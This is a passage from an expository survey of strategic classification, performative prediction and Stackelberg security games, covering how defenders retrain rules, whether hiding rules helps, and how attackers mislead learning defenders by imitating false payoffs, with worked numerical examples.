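With many features, the defender needs a way to search through possible rules. Hardt and colleagues found a fast method for what they call separable costs. In the simplest case, every set of features $x$ has a price $g(x)$, and moving from $x$ to $y$ costs the difference, or nothing if $y$ is cheaper:

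$$c(x,y) = \max\{0,\; g(y) - g(x)\}$$

People will move to the lowest-priced features that the rule accepts, so the defender loses nothing by accepting everyone whose features have a price of at least some threshold $t$. If acceptance is worth $v$, the people accepted are those with $g(x) > t - v$. The defender only needs to try different values of $t$ on labeled examples and keep the one that gives the fewest mistakes. In the score example, $g(x)$ is $x/3$ and $v$ is 1, and the method gives the cutoff of 52.

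This works even if the true rule $h$ is too complicated to learn efficiently, because no published rule could separate two people with the same price. Each can reach exactly what the other can. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best accuracy is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a local optimum is hard.

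Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They estimated by hand how much a spammer would lose by changing each feature of a review. Removing a web address, for example, counted as a large loss because the spammer wants people to visit it, while changing the number of words counted as a small one. They then simulated spammers whose true losses differed from these estimates. The method still beat a standard support vector machine when spammers changed their reviews only slightly. This is encouraging for defenders who have a rough idea of what people lose by changing their features, but the spammers' responses were simulated, and the test did not include the deserving applicants that the theory was also meant to cover.

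### Learning from altered features

Hardt and colleagues' method needs examples of people's original features, but once a rule is public, the defender sees only what people choose to present. In online strategic classification, people arrive one at a time. The defender sets a rule, and the next person alters their features in response. The defender sees the altered features, makes its decision and then learns whether the person was truly qualified. The last step assumes feedback that a defender may not get, since a lender rarely finds out whether someone it turned down would have repaid.

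Stackelberg regret is the number of mistakes the defender makes minus the number the best single rule would have made. Unlike ordinary regret, it accounts for how people would have responded to that rule, rather than assuming they would behave as they did under the defender's published rules. Most known results assume that some rule under consideration would make no mistakes once people had responded to it, in which case the Stackelberg regret is just the defender's number of mistakes.

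The standard bound on a deterministic defender's mistakes multiplies two numbers. One is the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner would make in the worst case if nobody altered their features. The other, $k_{\text{out}}$, is the largest number of different feature sets that any one person can present. According to *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025), earlier work showed that a deterministic defender can keep its mistakes to the order of this product, and that none can do better in general. So if each person can choose among ten feature sets, the defender may make about ten times as many mistakes as it would if nobody altered their features.

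Sometimes people's efforts to meet a published rule make them truly qualified. Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, give the example of students who study harder to reach a cutoff. If anyone who reaches 50 really is qualified, a cutoff of 50 makes no mistakes in the score example, because the people at 48 and 49 become qualified by reaching it. Sharma and Sun find that cautious rules do well in this setting. A school that isn't sure whether the true standard is 50 or 55 can publish 55, and the students at 53 and 54 will study enough to reach it. But the school risks rejecting qualified people at 50, 51 and 52, who can't reach 55.

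Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026), in *Online Learning with Improving Agents*, work out the smallest possible number of mistakes when people really improve. This number is never higher than the Littlestone dimension, and in one of their examples it is zero even though that dimension is infinite. In that example, every person whose status is in doubt can move to a certainly qualified position, so the defender accepts only those positions and waits for people to move. Their defender has the advantage of seeing each person's original features before it sets the rule. Still, the contrast suggests that a defender should find out whether people are gaming a measure or improving before it decides how strict to be.

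### Hiding the current rule

Organizations often keep their rules secret to prevent gaming. But outsiders can work out a rule from its decisions, as Lowd and Meek showed for spam filters. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) models people who estimate a hidden rule from the data they can get. Shao and colleagues consider people who know every past rule but not the current one, such as college applicants who have seen previous years' cutoffs.

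These people respond to a weighted average of past rules. Each rule counts $\delta$ times as much as the one after it, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. A higher $\delta$ means a longer memory. Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the rule can increase the worst-case number of mistakes, by a factor of about $1/(1-\delta)$ in some cases. In other cases the factor is $k_{\text{in}}$, the largest number of original feature sets that can lead to the same presentation.

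The factor of $1/(1-\delta)$ arises because people keep responding to rules the defender has dropped. Suppose applicants can take one of two courses, and the defender has long accepted the wrong one. It discovers its mistake and switches. Qualified applicants keep taking the old course until the new rule outweighs the old one in their memory, and the defender wrongly rejects them in the meantime. With $\delta = 0.9$, it would reject seven in a row, whereas it would have rejected none if it had announced the change.

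The factor of $k_{\text{in}}$ comes from wasted moves. People who know the rule stay where they are if nothing they could do would get them accepted, so the defender sees their true features and can learn from having wrongly rejected them. People who have to guess may move anyway, and then the defender can't tell which of several starting points they came from.

A defender that keeps its rule hidden can limit the damage by changing it less often. Shao and colleagues' method keeps each rule until it has made a fixed number of mistakes (12 if $\delta = 0.9$), by which time people's average of past rules is close to the current one. But this may fail if people learn by trial and error. When they use either of two popular learning algorithms at its usual settings, and there are only two possible rules, the defender's mistakes grow without limit, because people sometimes try their second-best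 option even after the defender has found the right rule.

These results undermine the common assumption that hiding a rule can only help a defender, since people who are wrong about the rule can be harder to classify than people who know it. But the results compare worst cases for deterministic defenders and assume that people know a great deal, so they don't show that secrecy hurts a defender whose applicants know almost nothing about its past decisions.

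### Retraining until nothing changes

Most organizations retrain on recent data instead of calculating how people will respond, and hope that the process settles down. In the score example it does, but at the wrong cutoff. Suppose the defender publishes 50, learns who was truly qualified, and switches to whichever cutoff would have made the fewest mistakes on the scores it saw. Three people present a score of 50, and two of them are unqualified, so a cutoff of 51 fits these data best. Once the defender publishes 51, three people present a score of 51, and only one is unqualified. A cutoff of 52 would reject two qualified people to keep out one unqualified person, so the defender stays at 51. It makes one mistake in every round, although it would make none if it published 52.

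A cutoff of 51 is a retraining fixed point, which means it is the best fit to the data people generate in response to it. Retraining never reveals that 52 is better, because the defender evaluates 52 on data from people who were aiming for 51.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of this process. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, for example, which makes default more likely. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that results when the defender uses the rule with parameters $\theta$, and let $\ell$ be the loss. Retraining finds the best rule for the data that the last rule produced:

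$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

The best rule instead solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where $\theta$ also determines the data. If people best-respond to the rule, the solution to the second problem is the defender's Stackelberg equilibrium. A retraining fixed point corresponds to a Nash equilibrium.

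Retraining always converges if the data don't react too strongly to the rule. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the data can shift per unit change in $\theta$, measured by the average distance the data points have to move. Let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the loss and $\beta$ a limit on how quickly its slope can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is 1/2, the distance at least halves every time. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the defender predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. A defender that retrains alternates between predicting 1 and 0 and is as wrong as possible every time. It would do best to always predict 1/2.

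Even when retraining converges, the result need not be the best rule. In another of their examples, a feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The defender predicts that an event will happen with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$, so a higher prediction makes the event more likely. The fixed point is $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, but the best choice is $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. If $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.2, a defender that starts from $\theta = 0$ moves to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to 0.25. At that point, when $X$ is $+1$, it predicts 75% and the event happens 75% of the time. The best rule has $\theta = 1/3$ and predicts 83% when the event happens 77% of the time, but its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the fixed point. The exaggerated prediction makes the event less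 uncertain, which reduces the error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

The difference is small in this example, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that, in general, the distance between a fixed point and the best rule is at most a constant multiple of $\varepsilon/\gamma$. A defender whose data barely change in response to its rule can therefore retrain and end up close to the best rule. When the data respond more strongly, a fixed point may be a very bad rule. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) includes an example in which retraining converges to the worst available rule whenever $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$.

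Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using real credit records for 18,357 people and a formula for how applicants would respond. Applicants could alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, and the lender retrained a logistic regression model on the altered records. Retraining converged within a few rounds when changes were hard for applicants to make and failed to converge when they were easy. Adjusting the model by one small step per round also converged when changes were hard, even though none of the settings met the theory's condition for that method. The condition is sufficient for convergence but seems stricter than necessary.

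*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, notes that this approach assumes people's responses are smooth instead of modeling what they want. That makes it widely applicable, but the convergence theorem doesn't cover the score example, because a count of mistakes jumps as the cutoff moves. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, later work extended the convergence results to neural networks and developed versions of retraining that limit how far the rule can move each time.

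### Fast and slow defenders

The theory of retraining assumes that people have fully adjusted to the current rule before the defender changes it. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) consider a defender who adjusts faster than people do, and conclude that whichever side adjusts more slowly becomes the leader.

Suppose a mail provider retrains its filter every few hours, and spammers redesign their messages once a week. A spammer who designs a message to beat today's filter will face different filters for most of the week. He does better to anticipate the retraining and pick the message that leads to the filter that suits him best. This makes him the leader and the provider the follower. If the provider instead left each filter in place for months, the spammers would adapt to the filter they saw, and the provider would lead. Zrnic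 and colleagues cite a real case of people leading, in which drivers for a ride-sharing platform sometimes logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then came back.

Let $\mu$ stand for how people alter their features, $L(\mu,\theta)$ for the defender's loss and $R(\mu,\theta)$ for theirs. Each side's best response carries the subscript BR. The slower side solves its own version of the leader's problem:

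$$\text{slow defender:}\;\; \min_\theta L\big(\mu_{\text{BR}}(\theta),\theta\big) \qquad\qquad \text{fast defender:}\;\; \min_\mu R\big(\mu,\theta_{\text{BR}}(\mu)\big)$$

Zrnic and colleagues prove that the two sides can reach these outcomes by learning, without knowing each other's payoffs. A fast defender only has to keep fitting its rule to the current data. A slow defender has to experiment by changing its rule slightly at random, waiting for people to adjust, measuring its loss and moving in directions that seem to help. Over $T$ such updates, its average loss approaches that of the best published rule at a rate of $T^{-1/4}$, so halving the guaranteed gap takes 16 times as many updates. Because the defender has to wait for people to adjust before each update, learning to lead can take a very long time if they adjust slowly.

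The defender may not gain enough from leading to justify the wait. Zrnic and colleagues solve a case in which the defender uses linear regression and people want high predictions. The simplest version has one feature, and the true outcome equals that feature's original value plus noise. Everyone can raise the feature by up to 2, and the defender predicts the outcome by multiplying the feature by a weight $\theta$. The table gives the result for each order of play.

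| | People raise the feature by | Defender's weight | People's gain | Defender's loss, apart from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow defender leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Fast defender follows | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Both sides do better when the defender is fast. People who face a slow defender take the weight as given and raise the feature as far as they can, so the defender must give it very little weight. People who face a fast defender know that raising the feature more will reduce its weight. If they raise it by $\mu$, the defender sets the weight to $1/(1+\mu^2)$ and they gain $\mu/(1+\mu^2)$, which is highest at $\mu = 1$. So they stop there, which leaves the defender with a more informative feature. The outcome with a slow defender is also the Nash equilibrium and the retraining fixed point, so the slow defender gains nothing by leading.

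The result depends on the defender's formula having no constant term and on the model treating people as a single player. With a constant term, the defender could subtract an increase that everybody makes, and the order of play would no longer affect its loss. If people acted separately, one person who raised the feature by 2 while everyone else stopped at 1 would gain 1 instead of 0.5, so separate applicants would find it hard to stop at 1. The single-player assumption is more plausible for drivers who coordinate, or for a spammer who sends a large share of the mail.

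Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability that somebody is qualified. Here only unqualified people alter their features, by a distance of up to $B$. Whatever the original data look like, neither side does worse with a fast defender than with a slow one, and in some cases both do strictly better. The defender benefits because, for any fixed rule, the change that helps unqualified people most also hurts the rule's predictions most. A fast defender follows, so it can fit its rule to the change people have actually made instead of preparing for that worst case, as a defender that leads must.

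They checked this in simulations with 100 data points, where the slower side made 50,000 updates and the faster side made 200 for each of them. When $B$ was 2 and either 10% or 50% of people were qualified, both sides clearly did better with a fast defender. When $B$ was 1, or when 90% of people were qualified, the order of play made no difference in the long run. In a second set of simulations, people could alter their features as much as they liked, but larger changes took more effort. Both sides again did better with a fast defender, and the advantage shrank as changes took more effort and as more people were qualified. A fast defender seems to help most when many people have a reason to cheat and can do so with little effort.

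All these results assume that one side adapts much faster than the other, so they may not apply when a defender and an opponent adjust at similar speeds. The proofs also require each side to have a single best response to anything the other does, which rules out the ties that caused trouble in the guard game. People must learn well enough that their average regret goes to zero, and a defender that wants to choose its role must be able to tell how quickly they adapt. Zrnic and colleagues studied the preferred order of play only for linear and logistic regression, so a defender with a different kind of model can't assume that adapting faster is better.

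People may also choose their own pace. A spammer who knows that the slower side leads could change his messages less often to take the lead. Zrnic and colleagues note that if both sides preferred to lead, each would try to be slower than the other, and they might never interact.

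## Security patrols that learn from attacks, and attackers who mislead them

A security agency can learn a patrol schedule by trying different schedules and seeing where attackers strike, much as Zrnic and colleagues' slow defender learns its rule. But everything the agency learns this way comes from the attackers, who may want to mislead it.

The usual model is the Stackelberg security game, which extends the guard game to any number of guards and targets. The defender has $m$ guards and a larger number $n$ of targets. Its mixed strategy comes down to a list of coverage probabilities, in which $c_i$ is the chance that a guard protects target $i$ and the total is at most $m$. With 10 guards and 50 targets, there are about 10 billion ways to place the guards, but either player can work out its expected payoff from the 50 coverages alone. If the attacker hits target $i$, the payoffs for the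 defender and the attacker are

$$u^d_i = c_i\,r^d_i + (1-c_i)\,p^d_i \qquad\qquad u^a_i = (1-c_i)\,r^a_i + c_i\,p^a_i$$

Each player gets its reward $r$ if the attack goes the way it wants and its penalty $p$ if not. As before, the attacker knows the coverages and attacks the target with the highest $u^a_i$.

The US Coast Guard, the Federal Air Marshal Service and the Los Angeles Airport Police all use algorithms based on such games, according to Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*. They call this "perhaps the biggest practical success story of computational game theory", but their evidence is that the algorithms are in regular use, and they give no measured effect on crime. Wildlife rangers record signs of poaching on their patrols and fit a model of the poachers' behavior to these records, as Nguyen, Sinha and He (2021) describe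 in *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*. The model then helps plan the next patrols.

### Learning a schedule from attacks

An agency that knows the attacker's payoffs can find, for each target, the patrol schedule that gives the agency the highest payoff while making that target the attacker's best choice. It then uses the best of these schedules. In practice, agencies estimate the attacker's payoffs from expert opinion and past attacks, and a bad estimate can lead to a poor schedule.

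Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, proposed learning from the attacker's responses instead. In the guard game, the attacker switches from A to B once the guard covers A more than 3/4 of the time. A defender who doesn't know this can cover A half the time, see an attack on A, and conclude that the switching point is higher. Each trial halves the remaining range, so seven trials locate the switching point to within one percentage point.

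With many targets, the defender searches a space with $n$ dimensions. Blum and colleagues use the fact that the schedules that draw an attack to a given target form a convex region: if two schedules both make target 5 the attacker's favorite, any mixture of them does too. The defender doesn't know where the region ends, but it can test any schedule by using it and watching whether the attacker picks that target. Known methods can find the best point in a convex region from such yes-or-no answers, as long as the search starts well inside it. Blum and colleagues find the starting points by searching restricted sets of schedules first and then widening them. Whenever the attacker hits a target not yet considered, the schedule in use is a point in a new region.

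Their method needs at most on the order of

$$n^{6.5}\Big(\log\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta} + L\Big)$$

observations to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best payoff with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $L$ measures how much detail it takes to describe the payoffs. It assumes that if any schedule can draw an attack to a target, some schedule does so with a small margin to spare. The method of Letchford and colleagues needs a number of observations that grows with the number of ways to place the guards, which quickly becomes enormous.

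*Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To* (Peng, Shen and colleagues, 2019) reduced the count to the order of $n^3L$, and *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (2022) reduced it to the order of $n^2L$, where $L$ is now the number of bits in each payoff. For ten targets, the power of $n$ is about 3.2 million in the earlier bound, 1,000 in the 2019 bound and 100 in the 2022 bound, though the bounds also contain other factors. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024) describes games in which the methods of Letchford and colleagues and of Peng and colleagues fail.

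Each observation is an attack, so even a hundred is a lot. Blum and colleagues accept that learning this way is questionable against terrorists, and recommend it for routine work against opponents such as smugglers. But a smuggler who comes back every week also has a good reason to mislead the agency.

### A lie that makes learning useless

Suppose the attacker in the guard game knows that the defender is searching for the switching point. In Gan and colleagues' example, the attacker behaves as if A were worth 1 to it instead of 3, so it hits A only when the guard covers A less than half the time. The defender learns to cover each target with probability 1/2, and the attacker keeps hitting A. The attacker's payoff rises from 3/4 to 3/2, and the defender's falls from −1/4 to −1/2. The defender can't detect the lie, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally could behave the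 same way.

The attacker gives up some of its gains during the trials. When the guard covers A 60% of the time, for example, the attacker has to hit B and gain 0.6, although A would bring 1.2. It never gives up more than 1 per trial, so even if it lost the maximum of 7 over seven trials, it would recover that in ten nights at an extra 3/4 per night. Gan and colleagues leave losses during the learning phase out of their model because they expect the defender to use the learned schedule for much longer than it took to learn.

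The attacker in this example pretends that the game is zero-sum. Gan and colleagues prove more generally that, in every security game of this kind, one of the attacker's best lies leads the defender to a maximin strategy, whatever the attacker's true payoffs.

The proof starts from what the defender can guarantee itself, $\bar u$. A defender who computes its best schedule will never settle for one that seems to be worth less than $\bar u$, because the maximin strategy yields at least that much against anybody. If it expects an attack on target $i$, it must therefore cover that target with at least the probability

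$$z_i = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{\bar u - p^d_i}{r^d_i - p^d_i}\right\}$$

No lie can reduce the coverage of the attacked target below this minimum. But a schedule that gives every target its own minimum is a maximin strategy. It guards every target as weakly as any lie could make it, and the attacker can choose the target it actually prefers. In the guard game, $\bar u$ is −1/2 and both minimums are 1/2.

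The attacker can induce this schedule by pretending to have zero-sum payoffs, with an adjustment if its favorite target has no coverage. Gan and colleagues show that every optimal lie leads to this schedule if the maximin strategy covers every target with a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Nguyen and Xu (2019), in *Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games*, prove the same result in a different way and give an example with three targets and one guard.

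| Target | Defender's payoff if the attack fails / succeeds | Attacker's payoff if the attack fails / succeeds | Coverage with an honest attacker | Coverage after the best lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / −3 | −3 / 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 3 / −2 | −1 / 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 / 0 | −1 / 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The attacker hits target 3 in both cases, but lying removes the guard from that target and raises the attacker's payoff from 1/3 to 1. A truly zero-sum attacker would have no interest in target 3, because a successful attack there doesn't hurt the defender. The lying attacker therefore pretends that the target is worth 1/3 to it, which is just enough to match the other two targets.

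The defender's payoff falls from 1/3 to 0, still above its guarantee of −1/3. In the guard game, the lie deprives the defender of exactly the 1/4 it would have gained by knowing the attacker's type. So lying can cancel the benefit of learning. A defender who ends up with its maximin strategy still has its guarantee, but it has suffered a series of attacks to find a schedule it could have computed on the first day.

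A defender may know enough to rule out some of the payoffs an attacker could pretend to have, for example by knowing roughly what drugs or ivory sell for. Nguyen and Xu show that if the believable payoffs include zero-sum ones, pretending to have those is still optimal, so an attacker whose payoffs are already zero-sum gains nothing by lying. In their simulations with narrower limits, the attacker gained more and the defender lost more when the attacker could misstate its payoffs by larger amounts or at more targets.

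### Lying in other games

In security games, the attacker always wants less coverage on the target it attacks and the defender always wants more. Nguyen and Xu use a couple's evening out to show what can happen in games without this structure. The leader prefers opera and the follower prefers basketball, but neither enjoys going alone. An honest follower ends up at the opera, but one who pretends to want basketball even without company gets the leader to commit to basketball. The follower does better this way than by pretending that the game is zero-sum, and the leader also gets more than its maximin payoff.

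Sometimes the follower's deception also benefits the leader. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −2 if they betray each other and −1 if they both cooperate. The leader betrays an honest follower because it expects the follower to betray in return. If the follower convincingly pretends to like mutual cooperation, the leader commits to cooperating and both get −1.

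Birmpas, Gan and colleagues (2020), in *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games*, work out how far a follower can go if it can imitate any payoffs at all. Let $M$ be the leader's maximin payoff, and suppose the follower wants the leader to choose the strategy $x$, to which the follower will respond with $j$. The leader can learn this outcome as its best option only if

$$u^L(x,j) \ge M$$

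The follower acts as if it would answer every leader strategy other than $x$ in the way that hurts the leader most. This threat fails if the leader's payoff at $(x,j)$ is below $M$, because the leader could get at least $M$ from its maximin strategy.

A suspicious leader could check whether any real payoffs would produce such responses, because real payoffs divide the leader's strategies into convex regions, one for each response. Birmpas and colleagues show that the follower can do just as well with responses that pass this check. It can compute suitable fake payoffs in polynomial time, and by accepting a very slightly lower payoff it can make its preferred outcome the leader's only equilibrium.

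A follower can gain a lot by misrepresenting its payoffs. In one game, the leader gets 1 if it plays top and the follower plays left, and 0 otherwise. The follower always gets 0.1 for playing right. For playing left, it gets 1 if the leader plays bottom and 0 if the leader plays top. Against an honest follower, the leader's best commitment is to play top with probability 0.9, which gives the leader 0.9 and the follower 0.1. If the follower acts as if right were worth 0.99, the leader must play bottom 99% of the time to get it to play left. The leader then gets 0.01 and the follower gets 0.99. According to *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023), work from 2022 extended the study of such lies to games in which the players move several times.

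### Committing to a policy

Gan and colleagues attribute the attacker's success to the defender always playing the schedule it has learned is best. In the guard game, the defender could instead cover A with probability 0.50 and B with probability 0.49 whenever the attacker seems to value the targets equally. An attacker who really valued them equally would prefer B, so an attacker who is only pretending to must also attack B. It gets 0.51 there, less than the 0.75 it would get by being honest.

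The defender can't make this change after every lesson. If it covered B slightly less than it should against an honest attacker, that attacker would hit B too. With coverages of 0.75 and 0.24, the defender would lose 0.76 on average instead of 0.25. It therefore has to decide whether to make the change separately for each type the attacker might seem to be.

Gan and colleagues call such a plan a policy. It assigns each attacker type a schedule and a target that the type would be willing to attack under that schedule. If the type is indifferent between targets, the defender can break the tie as before, by shifting coverage slightly. The defender commits to the policy, and the attacker then chooses which type to imitate. This is again a Stackelberg game, but the defender now commits to how it will use what it learns.

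Judging policies by their worst-case payoff doesn't help, because no policy can get more than the maximin payoff from an attacker whose payoffs really are zero-sum. By that standard, believing every lie is already optimal. Gan and colleagues instead compare the defender's payoff with what it would have received from the same attacker if that attacker had been honest. Let $\hat u(\theta)$ be the defender's payoff against an honest attacker of type $\theta$, and let $\beta_\theta$ be the type that this attacker would choose to imitate under the policy $\pi$. After shifting the payoffs so that none is negative, they define the policy's efficiency as

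$$\text{EoP}(\pi) = \min_{\theta}\; \frac{u^d\big(\pi(\beta_\theta)\big)}{\hat u(\theta)}$$

An efficiency of 1 means that the attacker's lying doesn't reduce the defender's payoff. In the guard game, after adding 1 to the defender's payoffs, the defender gets 3/4 against an honest attacker and 1/2 against a lying one, so a defender who believes what it sees has an efficiency of 2/3.

If the list of possible types is finite, the defender can find the most efficient policy in polynomial time. It sets a goal $\xi$ for the efficiency, checks whether any policy reaches it, and then raises or lowers the goal. To check a goal, it orders the types from the one that gives it the highest honest payoff to the one that gives it the lowest. For each type $\theta_\ell$ it computes a safe level of coverage at every target:

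$$h_i = \max\left\{0,\;\; \frac{\xi\,\hat u(\theta_\ell) - p^d_i}{r^d_i - p^d_i},\;\; \max_{k<\ell}\, \frac{r_i^{\theta_k} - u_{\theta_k}\big(\pi(\theta_k)\big)}{r_i^{\theta_k} - p_i^{\theta_k}}\right\}$$

The middle term is the coverage at which an attack on target $i$ would still leave the defender with a share $\xi$ of its honest payoff. The last term is the coverage that stops every earlier type from gaining by imitating this one. The policy directs type $\theta_\ell$ to the target it would prefer if the coverages were $h$. The schedule covers each target at its honest level or at $h_i$, whichever is lower.

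Suppose the attacker in the guard game either has its true payoffs or values both targets at 1. The policy considers the true type first and keeps its honest schedule, with coverage of 3/4 at A and 1/4 at B. This type attacks A and gets 3/4. For the type that values the targets equally, the safe coverage is 3/4 at A and 1/2 at B. Its honest schedule covers each target half the time, which is enough at B but not at A, so the policy keeps that schedule and directs the attack to B. The true attacker would now get only 1/2 by imitating this type, so it prefers to be honest. The efficiency rises to 1, apart from the small amount of coverage that the defender gives up to steer the attack.

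As in the example, the algorithm always produces a policy under which every type does best by acting on its true payoffs. In general Stackelberg games, finding the most efficient policy is NP-hard.

Gan, Xu and colleagues give an example in which a policy also beats ignoring the evidence. A ranger can patrol one of two areas. The poacher is equally likely to be either of two types, whose payoffs differ because of black-market prices. If both types were honest, the ranger would average 0.25. But one type gains by imitating the other, so a ranger who believes what she sees averages 0. A ranger who ignores the evidence and uses the best single schedule for both types also averages 0. The best policy keeps the schedules she would use if both types were honest, but directs the type that the other imitates to its other area. This policy averages 0.2475.

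### When the defender can't list the types

Gan and colleagues propose a rule for a defender that doesn't know which attacker types are possible. It is based on quantal response, a model of people who usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes. The defender plays the schedule that would be best against the type it has learned. Several targets will usually be tied as that type's favorite, and the defender steers the attack to one of them, choosing target $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\varphi u^d_i}$. It therefore favors targets where an attack would hurt it less, and a larger $\varphi$ strengthens this preference.

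The random choice between tied targets matters only to an attacker that lies about its payoffs, because the targets are then equal under its pretended payoffs but not its real ones. If the attacker in the guard game pretends to value the targets equally, it attacks A half the time and B half the time under this rule, so its average payoff is 1 instead of 3/2. That is still more than the 3/4 it would get by being honest.

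Gan and colleagues compared these approaches on random games with 100 possible attacker types. When they drew all the types at random, a defender who ignored lying did nearly as well as one with the optimal policy. When they added the zero-sum type, the defender who ignored lying became far less efficient than the one with the optimal policy. The optimal policy's efficiency stayed very high, sometimes close to 1, and the quantal-response rule usually came between the two. A defender therefore has much more to fear from lying if it would believe that an attacker simply wants to hurt it, as most security agencies probably would.

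### Lying for a few rounds

These models treat learning as one step, after which the attacker keeps its assumed identity for good. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, follow the two sides through a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the defender places its guards and the attacker picks a target without seeing the defender's choice. Both want the highest total payoff. The defender starts with a probability $p^\lambda$ for each attacker type $\lambda$ and updates it after every attack:

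$$p(\lambda \mid i_1,\dots,i_t) \;\propto\; p^\lambda \prod_{s=1}^{t} y^\lambda(i_s \mid i_1,\dots,i_{s-1})$$

Here $y^\lambda$ is the probability that type $\lambda$ would attack target $i_s$ after the earlier attacks. A naive defender calculates these probabilities as if every type always chose the target with the best immediate payoff, while an aware defender allows for the possibility that the attacker may be attacking deceptively. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each side's plan is a best response to the other's, and the defender's beliefs follow from the formula. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues prove that there is always such an equilibrium in which both plans depend only on the attacker's past choices, and this restriction makes the equilibrium much easier to compute.

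They then solved random games with two or three rounds, averaging the results of 220 games for each setting. The attacker lied most when the defender was unsure of its type, because a defender with a firm opinion is hard to mislead. It also lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had nearly enough guards to cover them all. It lied somewhat more in the first round of three-round games than in the first round of two-round games, since a successful lie could help it in both later rounds. In the last round it has no reason to lie, because the defender has no more decisions to make.

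They also compared three pairings in three-round games with five targets and two attacker types: a naive defender with an honest attacker, a naive defender with a lying attacker, and an aware defender with a lying attacker. The naive defender lost heavily to the lying attacker. The aware defender avoided most of that loss without committing to a policy, just by allowing for deception in what it saw. But it had to know the possible attacker types and their probabilities. The computation also grows quickly, and took more than 24 minutes for three rounds and five targets.

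When the defender announces its mixed strategy before each round, the attacker may have no reason to lie. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues prove that games with two targets, two attacker types and one guard have an honest equilibrium, in which the attacker always takes its best immediate payoff. The proof assumes that every reward is positive, every penalty is negative and the defender doesn't randomize over which mixed strategy to announce. It doesn't cover larger games or show that the honest equilibrium is the only one. The guard game, where the attacker gains so much by lying, differs in that the defender believes everything it sees.

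### Dropping the pretense

Gan and colleagues assume that the attacker never returns to its true behavior, since doing so would alert the defender. This assumption is mild when the defender is naive, because under the maximin schedule the attacker is already hitting the target it truly likes best and would gain nothing by changing.

The assumption matters much more for the remedy. The policy in the guard game discourages lying because an attacker who pretends to value the targets equally has to hit B. But once the defender has adopted the schedule of 0.50 and 0.49, the attacker could hit A and gain 1.5. The defender might not even notice the deception, because an attacker who really valued the targets equally would lose only 0.01 by choosing A and could easily do so by mistake. A defender who relies on such a policy needs a bigger margin between the targets, and a plan for what to do when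 an attacker's choice doesn't match the preferences it has shown.

The attacker can also lie about how carefully it chooses. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, study a defender who knows the attacker's payoffs and uses quantal response to predict its behavior:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda u^a_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda u^a_j}}$$

An attacker with $\lambda = 0$ picks targets at random, and one with a very large $\lambda$ always picks the best target. The table shows one of the games, with the defender's payoff listed first.

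| | Attack target 1 | Attack target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard target 1 | 10, 1 | −100, 0 |
| Guard target 2 | −20, 10 | 1, −1 |

A rational attacker always prefers target 1, so the defender should always guard it. The defender then gets 10 and the attacker gets 1. If the attacker instead strikes at random, the defender concludes that $\lambda = 0$ and moves its guard to target 2 to avoid losing 100. If the attacker keeps striking at random, it averages 4.5 and the defender averages −9.5.

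Here the attacker has a strong reason to stop pretending. With the guard fixed at target 2, the attacker can hit target 1 every time and gain 10, while the defender gets −20. The defender could have guaranteed itself about −15.2 by guarding target 1 about 16% of the time. So a defender who has been misled can do worse than its guarantee, unless the strategy it adopts happens to be its maximin strategy. Nguyen, Vu and colleagues propose a policy that assigns a schedule to each range of $\lambda$ the defender might learn. It greatly reduced the defender's losses in their simulations, but it too assumes that the attacker keeps up the pretense.

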